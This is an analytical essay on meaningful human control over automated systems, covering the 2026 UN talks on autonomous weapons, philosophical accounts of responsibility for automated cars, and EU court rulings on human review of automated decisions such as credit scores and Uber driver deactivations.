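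The dispute over word order reflected a more important one about when people must exercise control. Under the chair's compromise, they could do so directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that an attack would comply with the law. Norway objected that this suggested a decision before launch would always be enough. It cited attackers' duty to take constant care under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians. Norway therefore wanted people to remain able to act on their judgements, including when changed circumstances require them to reassess an attack.

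Singapore thought a similar Irish proposal implied constant control, which would be impossible for fast weapons. Norway replied that the proposal meant only that if the law requires a person to make a judgement at some moment, she must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. Israel did not think humanitarian law required a human determination for each use, and wanted measures taken before use to count.

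Pakistan put the disagreement most clearly by distinguishing care from capacity. A commander who prepares diligently has taken care, but she may have no way to stop the weapon once she has launched it. Her diligence is enough if the law requires only care, but if it requires capacity, an investigator also has to examine the weapon. Norway and Pakistan have the stronger argument for missions that last long enough for the facts to change, while Singapore's point still holds for a defence that lasts a few seconds.

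Delegates also disagreed about whether the detailed measures were compulsory. Israel called them practical tools, while Egypt and the ICRC thought states needed all of them. The ICRC added that the measures were already general, since they set no maximum area or duration. Nigeria and Norway wanted to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which the chair's latest wording had left out. Norway liked this limit because it would let an operator approve a few attacks at first but require further authorisation for any more.

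### The final report of September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, though the report is officially dated 4 September because the chair had proposed stopping the clock. Human Rights Watch called the result "significantly watered down" and blamed states including Russia and the United States. The table compares the December draft with the final report as Human Rights Watch and the delegations described it.

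| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central phrase | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement, exercised directly or indirectly |
| Ethics | Chain of command must give due regard to ethical considerations | Reference removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | References removed |
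| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Not included; later restored | References removed |
| Changes to mission parameters | System should not make significant changes without human intervention | France lists this limit among the missing elements |

Human Rights Watch also says that the report narrowed its scope from international law in general to humanitarian law, but the change may be slightly smaller than that. When in den Bosch presented the report the following week, he referred to the international law that applies in armed conflict. Norway had earlier understood similar wording to include human rights law where it applies in war.

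Removing design and development matters because armies settle much of what an operator can do long before a battle. If an engineer leaves out a radio link, the operator cannot cancel an attack, however well trained. According to in den Bosch, the report still contains measures for reducing risk at various stages of a weapon's life, not only during use. But the removal makes it harder to argue from this text that a manufacturer should have built the weapon differently.

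The four technical terms would have been useful to an investigator. In another United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom explained that traceability generally means being able to reconstruct a system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs. This is different from finding the person responsible, but an investigator would need that reconstruction to determine whether an officer gave a bad order or the machine processed a good one incorrectly. The United Kingdom was prepared to rely on explainability instead, and said none of the terms had a distinct legal meaning. The United Arab Emirates and others questioned how predictable and reliable a system would have to be. Australia suggested adding "adequately", which would have kept the terms but left the required level open.

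France and the United States described the report as an important step that left technical questions open, including when to review a modified weapon. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply judgement and control. Its absence may be the most serious gap, since officers need to know what "judgement and control" requires of them.

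### What states thought they had agreed

Before the adoption, in den Bosch recorded how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, the test was what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A government therefore cannot avoid the description by calling a weapon a reconnaissance drone that sometimes attacks.

The chair also distinguished between specific targets that people identify and categories of target that a machine searches for. If personnel pick out a particular formation of vehicles, they have chosen a specific group of targets. If they set a weapon to search for any tank, the weapon selects which tanks to engage, so it still meets the description of an autonomous weapon. An army that wants its weapon to fall outside that description might therefore call everything in an area one "formation", but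 the chair's explanation gives others some grounds to object.

Turkey used the same meeting to limit the report's legal effect. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement created no legal standard beyond humanitarian law and did not require constant direct control. Turkey read "must" in the text as describing obligations that each state already had, which matters because Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I. It also opposed treating the report as a step towards a binding treaty. Turkey could therefore join the consensus without changing how its forces operate.

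The conference in November was supposed to decide what to do with the report. Seventy of the CCW's 128 parties supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The parties decide by consensus, so a majority could not impose one.

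On 21 November, countries settled for the two-year process to develop an instrument. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that delegations chose the word "develop" because some objected to "negotiate", and that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Anews notes that the experts can still recommend a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted the outcome and urged governments to act on a call for negotiations that 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the previous month. Those states could try to write a treaty outside the CCW, but South Africa, which also wants negotiations, has warned against this. A treaty made without the main military powers might bind few of the armies most likely to use the weapons.

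### The same disagreement in a contract

The American company Anthropic and the US defence department had meanwhile argued over contract terms on human control. Anthropic's terms of use barred customers from using its AI model Claude for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, or for mass domestic surveillance. According to Varella's March 2026 account for a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, the department pressed the company to change its terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, saying that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons and that the necessary oversight did not exist. The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

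A few hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. According to Varella, the alleged wording bars the department from using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If that wording is accurate, OpenAI's restriction depends on such a requirement, whereas Anthropic's applied regardless of the law.

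OpenAI could find the clause difficult to enforce, because American diplomats have said in Geneva that humanitarian law does not require human control as such. If they are right, the clause has to rely on American law or the Defense Department's own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, and OpenAI could argue that this amounts to requiring human control. The department could answer that American diplomats spent years distinguishing the two. Either argument could succeed, and a judge would have little else to go on in the clause's reported wording.

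The department reasonably objected to letting a supplier decide how the armed forces may fight, since voters cannot remove a company's chief executive. Some of Anthropic's sympathisers would partly agree. Varella cites five academics who argue that companies cannot be the last check on unreasonable government demands. The department also quickly found another supplier, which shows how little one company's limit can do. Anthropic's restriction covered fully autonomous weapons, and it did not obviously prevent officers from using a model to suggest targets that they then approved.

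### A munition over a valley for two hours

The two approaches to human control would treat many missions the same way, and their differences are easiest to see when the facts change after launch. Suppose an officer wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars in a valley 10 kilometres long and 10 wide. She sends a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until its sensors detect a target and then dives into it. It can search for two hours, after which it destroys itself. It has no radio link, so she cannot see what its sensors detect or call it back.

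At launch, the officer's reconnaissance shows two radars in open fields, several kilometres from the valley's only village. Eighty minutes later, enemy soldiers move one of them next to the village school, where families are sheltering. The munition finds and destroys the radar, and the explosion kills 12 civilians. The enemy should not have put the radar there, but the officer's side still had to take the danger to civilians into account.

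Under the chair's explanation, the munition is an autonomous weapon because the officer specified a category of target and the munition selected which radar to hit. If she had identified one particular group of radars and the munition could attack nothing else, it would probably not have met the description.

Under the kind of binding limits the ICRC wants, an investigator would first check the target. The munition would pass this check because a military radar is a military objective by nature. It also operates in a defined area for a fixed time, has a self-destruct mechanism, and carries a single warhead, which limits it to one engagement. It would meet several measures in the December draft, which accepted self-destruction in place of a radio link.

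The officer would have more trouble showing that she could anticipate and limit the effects for the whole two hours. A vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour crosses the valley in ten minutes, so her information at launch about who was where soon became unreliable. Because the draft set no maximum area or duration, the investigator would still have to judge whether this combination of the two was too much. Under Norway's wording, someone needed to reassess the attack once the radar moved, but nobody was able to act on the result.

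She could have met that objection by using a munition with a radio link, or by searching a smaller area for less time. Multiplying area by time gives a crude measure of exposure. The original mission comes to 200 square-kilometre hours, while a 20-minute search of a 3-by-3-kilometre area around the radars comes to only 3. An officer could calculate this measure before launch, but it does not account for how many people live in the area, so it would be unwise to base a treaty on it alone.

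Under existing law alone, the investigator would start with what the officer knew. If she reasonably expected the radars to stay in the fields and took feasible precautions, she may not be legally to blame for the deaths. The size of the area and the lack of a link would be evidence about her precautions, but neither would be a breach in itself. Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive, but without a link, this did not become apparent to her.

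A prosecutor could still build a strong case by showing that these radars often move and that a linked munition was available. The officer would then have chosen a weapon that prevented her from noticing a change she should have expected. This makes West's view that courts can manage with existing law more plausible here than campaigners sometimes allow. But the prosecutor would have to prove what the officer should have expected and which alternatives she had.

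Changing the mission changes how far the two approaches disagree:

| Mission | Under binding limits | Under existing law alone |
|---|---|---|
| Radars in empty desert, two hours | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Radars in the valley, two hours, no link | Doubtful, because the effects are hard to anticipate throughout | Depends on what the officer knew and which precautions were feasible |
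| Radars in the valley, small area, 20 minutes, with a link | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Armed people in the valley, two hours | Banned under the ICRC's proposal | Allowed only if the weapon can comply with humanitarian law, including by sparing civilians and people who surrender |

Existing law and the ICRC's proposed ban differ most over autonomous weapons used against armed people. A government relying on existing law could test such a weapon, decide that it distinguishes fighters well enough and use it. The ban would forbid that use whatever the test showed. If sensors improved until they could reliably recognise surrender, the ban would forbid some lawful attacks. The ICRC thinks sensors are unlikely to become that reliable in realistic battles, and a government that disagrees would need evidence from conditions much messier than a test range.

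For now, a court would have to judge the officer under existing law, because the September report is not binding. It would also need evidence about the munition. If the 12 civilians had died because the munition mistook the school's rooftop equipment for a radar, the investigator would want to examine its sensor data. The munition had no link for sending data and exploded on impact, so the data would be lost unless its designers had included a recorder that could survive the blast.

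## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

A recorder might show what the munition detected before it dived, but it would not establish who is responsible for the 12 deaths. The officer may have had no way to know that the enemy had moved a radar next to the school. The engineers did not decide where or when to use the munition, and the munition itself cannot be held responsible. Philosophers had described this kind of responsibility gap years before Article 36 called for meaningful human control, and some have since tried to work out what kind of control would close it.

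### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004 by considering machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. People usually hold someone responsible for a machine only if she could have predicted and prevented what it did. If the machine's behaviour changes with experience, neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict it, so Matthias thought it unfair to blame either of them. In 2007 Robert Sparrow argued similarly that if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity, it would be unfair to blame the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself. Because he thought a just war requires somebody to answer for such deaths, he concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

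Both arguments assume that responsibility requires control and that autonomous machines take control away from people. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) accepts the first assumption but rejects the second. It argues that people can remain in control of a highly autonomous system if engineers and institutions design for it.

The gap is mostly about blame. Some forms of civil liability require only a fairly simple causal link, so a government could make a manufacturer pay for every death without asking what its staff knew. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that if a government names someone who lacked these as responsible, the result may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

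### Guidance control

Their account adapts a theory of free will that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. On this theory, a person is morally responsible for an action if she had "guidance control" over it, which means that the process that led to the action was her own and was moderately responsive to reasons.

A man with a severe fear of open spaces might see someone collapse in the street, know that he ought to help, and still be unable to leave his house. His decision process does not respond to a reason he accepts, so he lacks guidance control. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. By contrast, a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made that process her own and is responsible for the result.

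Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend Fischer and Ravizza's theory by treating a machine as part of the process through which people act. The theory allows this because it only requires the process to have the right features, which it could have even if some of it ran on a computer. If responsibility instead depended on a special human power to escape ordinary causes, handing any decision to a machine would end responsibility for that decision.

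### Tracking and tracing

The first feature becomes the tracking condition. A system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and it must be possible to demonstrate and verify this. *Meaningful human control* (2021) compares tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the room's temperature. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that control in this sense depends more on whether the system's behaviour changes when people's reasons change than on the kind of causal connection engineers usually have in mind, such as a steering wheel that turns the wheels.

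Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make this more exact with an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander relies on a sensor to find out whether children are near a target. The sensor tracks that fact only if both of these are true:

- If children were there, the sensor would detect them.
- If no children were there, the sensor would not report any.

Both statements are about what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough to prove them. In one well-known case, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It gave correct answers until somebody showed it a husky in the snow. A weapon or a car also has to act on what it detects as the relevant people's reasons require. No sensor is perfect, so somebody must decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

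The second feature, ownership, becomes the tracing condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. She need not be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink when she knew she would be driving.

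Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who deliberately uses a weapon in an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, is in control of it. The weapon responds to her reasons, though they are bad, and she is to blame.

### A driver told to supervise

The two conditions are easier to tell apart in a partly automated car. Suppose a car steers and brakes itself on the motorway, but the manual requires the driver to supervise it at all times. The driver has her hands on the wheel and is travelling at 108 kilometres an hour, or 30 metres a second. A white lorry has stopped across the road, and the software classifies the lorry's side as sky, as happened in a fatal crash in 2016. The alarm sounds when the car is 60 metres from the lorry.

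Braking hard from that speed takes about 60 metres, so the driver would have to brake the instant she heard the alarm. If she needs a second and a half to react, she travels 45 metres first and hits the lorry at more than 90 kilometres an hour.

The tracking condition applies to the car and driver together, so they might satisfy it if the driver could correct the software's mistake. This driver has a very strong reason to stop, but neither she nor the software can respond to it in time. Tracking therefore fails, even though the car may follow her other wishes, such as her preferred route and speed.

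Whether the tracing condition is met depends on what people knew. The driver accepts responsibility for supervising the car but believes it can detect any large obstacle. The engineers know about the late alarm but assume that crashes are the driver's responsibility. No single person both understands the problem and accepts responsibility, so no one meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and call it a responsibility gap.

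Small changes to the case give different results:

| Version of the case | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 60 metres; driver overestimates the car; engineers leave responsibility to her | Fails | Fails |
| The same car, but its chief engineer knows about the late alarm and accepts that she must answer for it | Fails | Met |
| Alarm at 200 metres; driver and engineers as in the first version | Met for stopped lorries | Fails |
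| Alarm at 200 metres; driver trained in the car's limits and aware of her responsibility | Met for stopped lorries | Met |

With the earlier alarm, the driver could take three seconds to react and still stop 50 metres short of the lorry. Her hands are on the wheel in every version, so holding the controls cannot explain the difference. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* likewise calls the requirement that an operator merely be somewhere in the process "excessively loose", since an operator may have too little time or information.

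Control can also exist when nobody is operating the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful control, even with its passengers asleep, if planners gave it a lane separate from cyclists. The vehicle would follow the reasons of the people who wrote the traffic rules, and a trained manager at the operating company could satisfy the tracing condition.

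Another scholar, Roorda, had argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep sufficient control of a weapon without an operator at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree in principle that people can control weapons at a distance, but doubt that following a procedure ensures that a busy general understands what the weapon will do.

### From two conditions to an audit

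An auditor cannot do much with an instruction to check whether a car "tracks reasons", so later researchers have divided reasons into kinds. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, distinguishes moral reasons such as obeying the law, strategic ones such as going home, tactical ones such as overtaking, and operational ones such as steering. The car in the example tracks strategic reasons well but fails to track operational ones.

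In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) tries to make the account usable for any autonomous system. Calvert derived nine principles by comparing research on defence, driving and healthcare with related ideas about responsible design. Two are tracking and tracing. Another separates "proximal" people, such as the driver, from "distal" ones, such as designers and regulators, who influence the system from further away. An assessment should also cover the whole system, including the road and the training, and be useful both for designing a system and for judging one already in operation.

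Calvert also wants control to improve over time. A driver may learn from experience how the car behaves, the manufacturer can change the software after a crash, and a regulator can require better training. The remaining principles are to involve a broad range of affected people, to make clear which tasks belong to the person and which to the machine, and to build in redundancy so that one failure does not remove all control. Redundancy was not part of the original theory. In the car, a radar sensor might detect the lorry when the camera misses it.

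These principles show what to examine, but they don't define what counts as passing. Calvert's framework leaves out the technical work of making software respond to human reasons, which is the part that failed when the car reached the lorry. Work on tracing has progressed further. Calvert describes earlier work that scores how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control. A regulator could require a minimum score, but somebody would have to justify the figure.

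An auditor of the supervised car could start by checking how much time there is to react. She could stage obstacles on a test track, vary the light and the colour of the lorry, and record how often the car and driver together stop in time. Varying the conditions matters because tracking concerns how the car and driver would respond in different circumstances. She could also compare the warning time with how long ordinary drivers take to react, including drivers who have been idle for an hour.

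For tracing, the auditor could test whether drivers know the car's actual limits and ask the engineers who they think must answer for a crash. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that the research on Tesla users drew on interviews with 103 of them. It also says that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control the outcome. The auditor should therefore check whether the responsible manager can order a recall.

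Interviews alone could mislead the auditor, since a driver may feel in control of a car that would not let them stop in time. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) addresses this by relating measurements of drivers' behaviour to the experiences they report in questionnaires and interviews. If drivers report strong control but react too late on the track, the auditor has found a danger that neither kind of evidence would have revealed alone.

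### Whose reasons count

The driver, the lorry's owner and the government all want the car to stop, but people's reasons often conflict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately do not specify whose reasons a system should track. They may be the operator's, the designer's or the legislature's, and choosing between them is a moral decision. This arguably leaves out much of what a regulator needs to know.

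Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, examines three proposals for filling the gap. One, from Veluwenkamp (2022) in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, is that systems should track only good reasons, rather than whatever motivates the user. A car could then refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed. But it might also refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino, and many people would think a car shouldn't do that.

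Another proposal is to set moral limits on a system's operation in advance. Designers could forbid the car to leave the road except in an emergency, and forbid it to judge where its passenger wants to go. These limits solve both of those cases, but only because someone anticipated them.

The third proposal ranks reasons by how directly they influence the system's behaviour. In its example, a driver asks to take the wheel, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes control back, because her immediate wish to drive is not allowed to override the more distant reason of safety.

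Kozlovski objects that all three approaches assume the reasons, once identified, will point to one best choice, when often they do not. An officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages might reasonably negotiate or punish, and no calculation would prove either choice best. A system that gave each reason an exact weight would be inventing a unit of measurement. Kozlovski suggests that designers could have systems flag such cases for a person to decide, or could draw on philosophical methods for choosing when reasons don't settle the matter, but leaves the details to future research.

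This objection is very serious for software that recommends which of two patients should receive an organ. It is much less serious for the car, because nobody thinks the reasons for and against hitting a lorry are evenly balanced. The law can also settle some conflicts by authority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect automated cars to follow the public rules of the road, whatever an individual driver thinks of them. A traffic code sets the priorities that the manufacturer and the auditor should use, although it does not prove that those priorities are morally correct.

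*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) raises a related difficulty. On some moral theories, everyone has a reason to do anything that makes the world better. Such reasons do not belong to anyone in particular, so we cannot tell who is responsible from the fact that a system tracks them. A defender of the account can reply that the tracing condition was always mainly meant to find the responsible person. That is fair, but it makes the account depend more heavily on tracing.

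### Blame, or a candidate for blame

Tracing alone does not show that anyone is guilty. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, and people variously blamed the test driver, the engineers, the company and the legislators who had allowed such cars on the road. Kozlovski points out that a company cannot satisfy the tracing condition by arbitrarily naming one of them. The person named needs suitable training, and the system must allow her to act on her responsibility.

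Someone who meets those requirements may still be blameless. A pilot can understand her aircraft, accept responsibility for it and check it properly before take-off, yet still crash because an inspector missed a cracked part. An investigator who applies the tracing condition will find that the pilot can answer questions about the flight, but whether she deserves blame depends on what she did.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that tracing ensures somebody is able and motivated to prevent failures, as well as identifying someone to blame afterwards. Prevention seems the better use of the condition in law. In Bovens's terms, tracing supplies an actor who can explain the system's conduct to a forum, which must still judge that conduct before imposing consequences. A law that automatically held the traced person guilty would encourage companies to give the role to somebody with little power.

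A doctor who follows software that recommends one patient over another may understand the software's general limits but still be unable to say why it made that recommendation. Kozlovski notes that AI-generated explanations can sound convincing without reflecting how the system reached its result. In later work that Kozlovski quotes, Santoni de Sio considers explainable software useful, but neither necessary nor sufficient, for closing responsibility gaps.

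### A ban in disguise

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Wood (2026) argues that some versions of the demand for meaningful human control would ban autonomous weapons. If a person must control each attack, no army may use a weapon that selects targets after launch. That would also rule out existing missile defences, which often work without an operator's approval and which few people want to abolish. Wood calls such a demand a "ban in disguise" when campaigners present it as a condition for using autonomous weapons.

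Campaign groups that use the demand for control to argue for a ban do little to hide it. Wood quotes Human Rights Watch saying in 2016 that only a ban could guarantee control over individual attacks, and acknowledges that such groups also call openly for one. Wood's objection mostly doesn't apply to the ICRC's more recent position, which requires people to control an attack's effects but not to watch the weapon constantly. But Wood's argument shows that a campaigner who wants a ban needs reasons beyond the word "control", because people can control many things they are not supervising.

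Wood thinks setting limits in advance can be enough for control. Suppose an anti-tank weapon cannot tell tanks from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or launch it at night when no one is likely to be driving a bulldozer. She has controlled the weapon through the rules it follows, even though she cannot intervene after launch. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning during a mission, and assumes that users are competent and trying to obey the law.

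Wood therefore rejects the tracking condition as too demanding. A thermostat set to 72 degrees Fahrenheit is under its owner's control, but it will not turn up the heat when a visitor's medical condition calls for a warmer office. If the visitor falls ill, the owner forgot to adjust the thermostat but still had control of it. Similarly, a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun but not where the bullets land, and he is to blame because he used the gun so recklessly.

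Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer part of this by including the owner in the system. The thermostat and an attentive owner together would respond to the visitor's needs, so the failure lies with the owner. They agree with Wood that nobody has to be operating a machine for it to be under control, but they disagree about what has to be controlled. Wood is satisfied if the commander controls the weapon and can reasonably foresee its effects, whereas the tracking condition also requires the system to respond when the morally important facts change.

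If the officer who sent a munition over the valley understood its limits and reasonably expected the radars to stay in the fields, Wood could say that she controlled it and had bad luck. Under the tracking condition she lacked meaningful control, because nothing in the system could respond when a radar moved next to the school. Wood is right that she could be to blame even if the system failed the tracking condition, since a reckless launch would be her own decision. Tracking therefore works better as a requirement for designers than as a test of guilt. An army that applied it would fit a radio link or shorten the mission, which might save the families even if a court would have acquitted the officer.

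Wood is more worried about software that recommends targets for people to approve. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon has to think beforehand about where it will go and who might be there. But an analyst who receives a recommendation may defer to it, particularly if she believes the software draws on more information than she could consider. Wood calls such software "will-offloading" when people use it this way, and argues that they lack meaningful control even if a person makes the final choice in every strike.

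## Human review of automated decisions about people

A bank employee who confirms automated refusals of credit plays a similar role to an analyst who approves whatever targeting software recommends. Civilian law has developed the idea of control further because courts and regulators have had to decide particular cases. Taken together, their rulings and guidance come close to a definition, in which people control an automated decision if somebody competent has the real power to examine and change it. Regulators and judges worked this out to fill a gap in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, because European legislators never wrote such a definition into a statute.

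### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if the person affected never invokes the right.

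A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Article 22 does not apply to a decision that is only partly automated. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that processing is automated "where it is carried out without human intervention". Taken literally, that would let a bank avoid the article by having an employee click "confirm" without reviewing the decision. The bank would also have less to explain, because the right to useful information about how a system reaches its decisions covers only decisions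 under Article 22, as Metikoš (2023) notes in writing about three Dutch rulings on taxi apps.

### What counts as a review

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, rejects the literal reading of Article 22 in its guidelines. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, quotes the guidelines' statements that a company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Under the guidelines, reviewers should also be competent and consider all the relevant data.

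The Dutch regulator says that, in practice, reviewers need to know how to make the decision themselves and, at least in general terms, how the algorithm reaches its results. In medicine, one person may not be able to master both, so the regulator suggests using a team.

Reviewers should also be able to consider facts that the software lacks, because a reviewer who sees only the algorithm's figures and cannot ask for more has little to add. In one of the regulator's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day.

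The regulator sets no minimum time per case because the right amount depends on the decision. It wants organisations to know how many cases each reviewer handles a day and whether reviewers have a daily quota. Reviewers must be allowed to overrule the algorithm and must do so when necessary. A manager who can see that an alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never learned how to correct it in the system, cannot use their authority to overrule it.

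Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories. Advisers could formally override it, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often prevented them from doing so, according to *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons' summary of a report by the EU institutions' privacy supervisor.

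An organisation can test its reviewers by having them decide some cases before they see the algorithm's result, then comparing their decisions with the algorithm's. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's draft guidance also suggests counting how often reviewers reject a result and planting errors for them to find, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reports. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* lists override rates among the figures the authority wants organisations to monitor.

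Override rates are hard to interpret on their own, because a reviewer who never disagrees may be careless or may be working with very good software. Planted errors help distinguish the two. If a bank inserts 50 plainly wrong refusals and the reviewer confirms 48 of them, the software's accuracy cannot explain why she agreed.

The Dutch regulator doesn't claim that human review always improves a decision. Reviewers have biases too, and some distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. Experiments can measure how often reviewers catch errors, but a court applying Article 22 first has to decide whether a review took place.

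### A score that settles the outcome

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains the Court of Justice's first interpretation of Article 22, from December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

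A court in Wiesbaden asked whether calculating a credit score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) sets out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a score. On the third condition, they relied on the German court's finding that banks refused applicants with low scores "in almost all cases". They concluded that a score is itself an automated decision if it plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit.

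The judges were worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could decline to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender would be unable to explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

After this ruling, a bank employee's signature on the refusal does not take the score outside Article 22. But the court did not say how often a lender must depart from the scores before they stop being decisive. A bank that follows 99% of low scores is in the same position as OQ's lender, but it is arguable whether one that follows 70% is. The ruling is also little help to a bank that calculates scores itself, since its dispute would probably be about what its own reviewers did.

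Public authorities often use software only to choose whom to investigate. The Dutch regulator advised in October 2024 that the Dutch tax, benefits and customs authorities need no specific legal basis for such selection, subject to conditions, if it leads only to enquiries and any consequences follow a meaningful human review (Tweede Kamer, 2025). That seems compatible with the SCHUFA ruling as long as officials clear a good share of the people they investigate. If they penalised nearly everyone the software selected, its selection would look much like SCHUFA's score.

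### The reviewers in Kraków

Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them much of their income, and nobody at Uber had spoken to them personally. The drivers wanted information about the decisions, but Uber had to explain the logic behind the decisions only if they were solely automated.

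Uber replied that a team in Kraków had reviewed the cases. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, the court held that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". Uber had not established what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. The drivers therefore did not have to prove that the Kraków team was careless, which would have been very hard to do from outside the company. This fits the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires companies to be able to show that they comply.

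The second Uber case concerned how the app matches drivers with passengers, sets prices and calculates ratings. According to WageIndicator, drivers in the Ola case asked about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys. The questions were whether such processing significantly affected them and whether Ola could rely on an exception. The system that allocates journeys largely determines what a driver earns, even though any single journey hardly matters to her.

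The drivers mostly won. IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings* reports that the court recognised their right to meaningful information about the logic of systems for matching, fraud detection and pricing. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that the judges rejected the companies' argument about trade secrets and required both to disclose the data behind the fraud scores and earnings profiles. Despite that title, the rulings were about data. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

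The Court of Justice addressed trade secrets again in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a complex formula was not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

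Uber's deactivations also led to one of the largest fines under the GDPR. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined the company €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber had automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. It had also told drivers too little about the automation.

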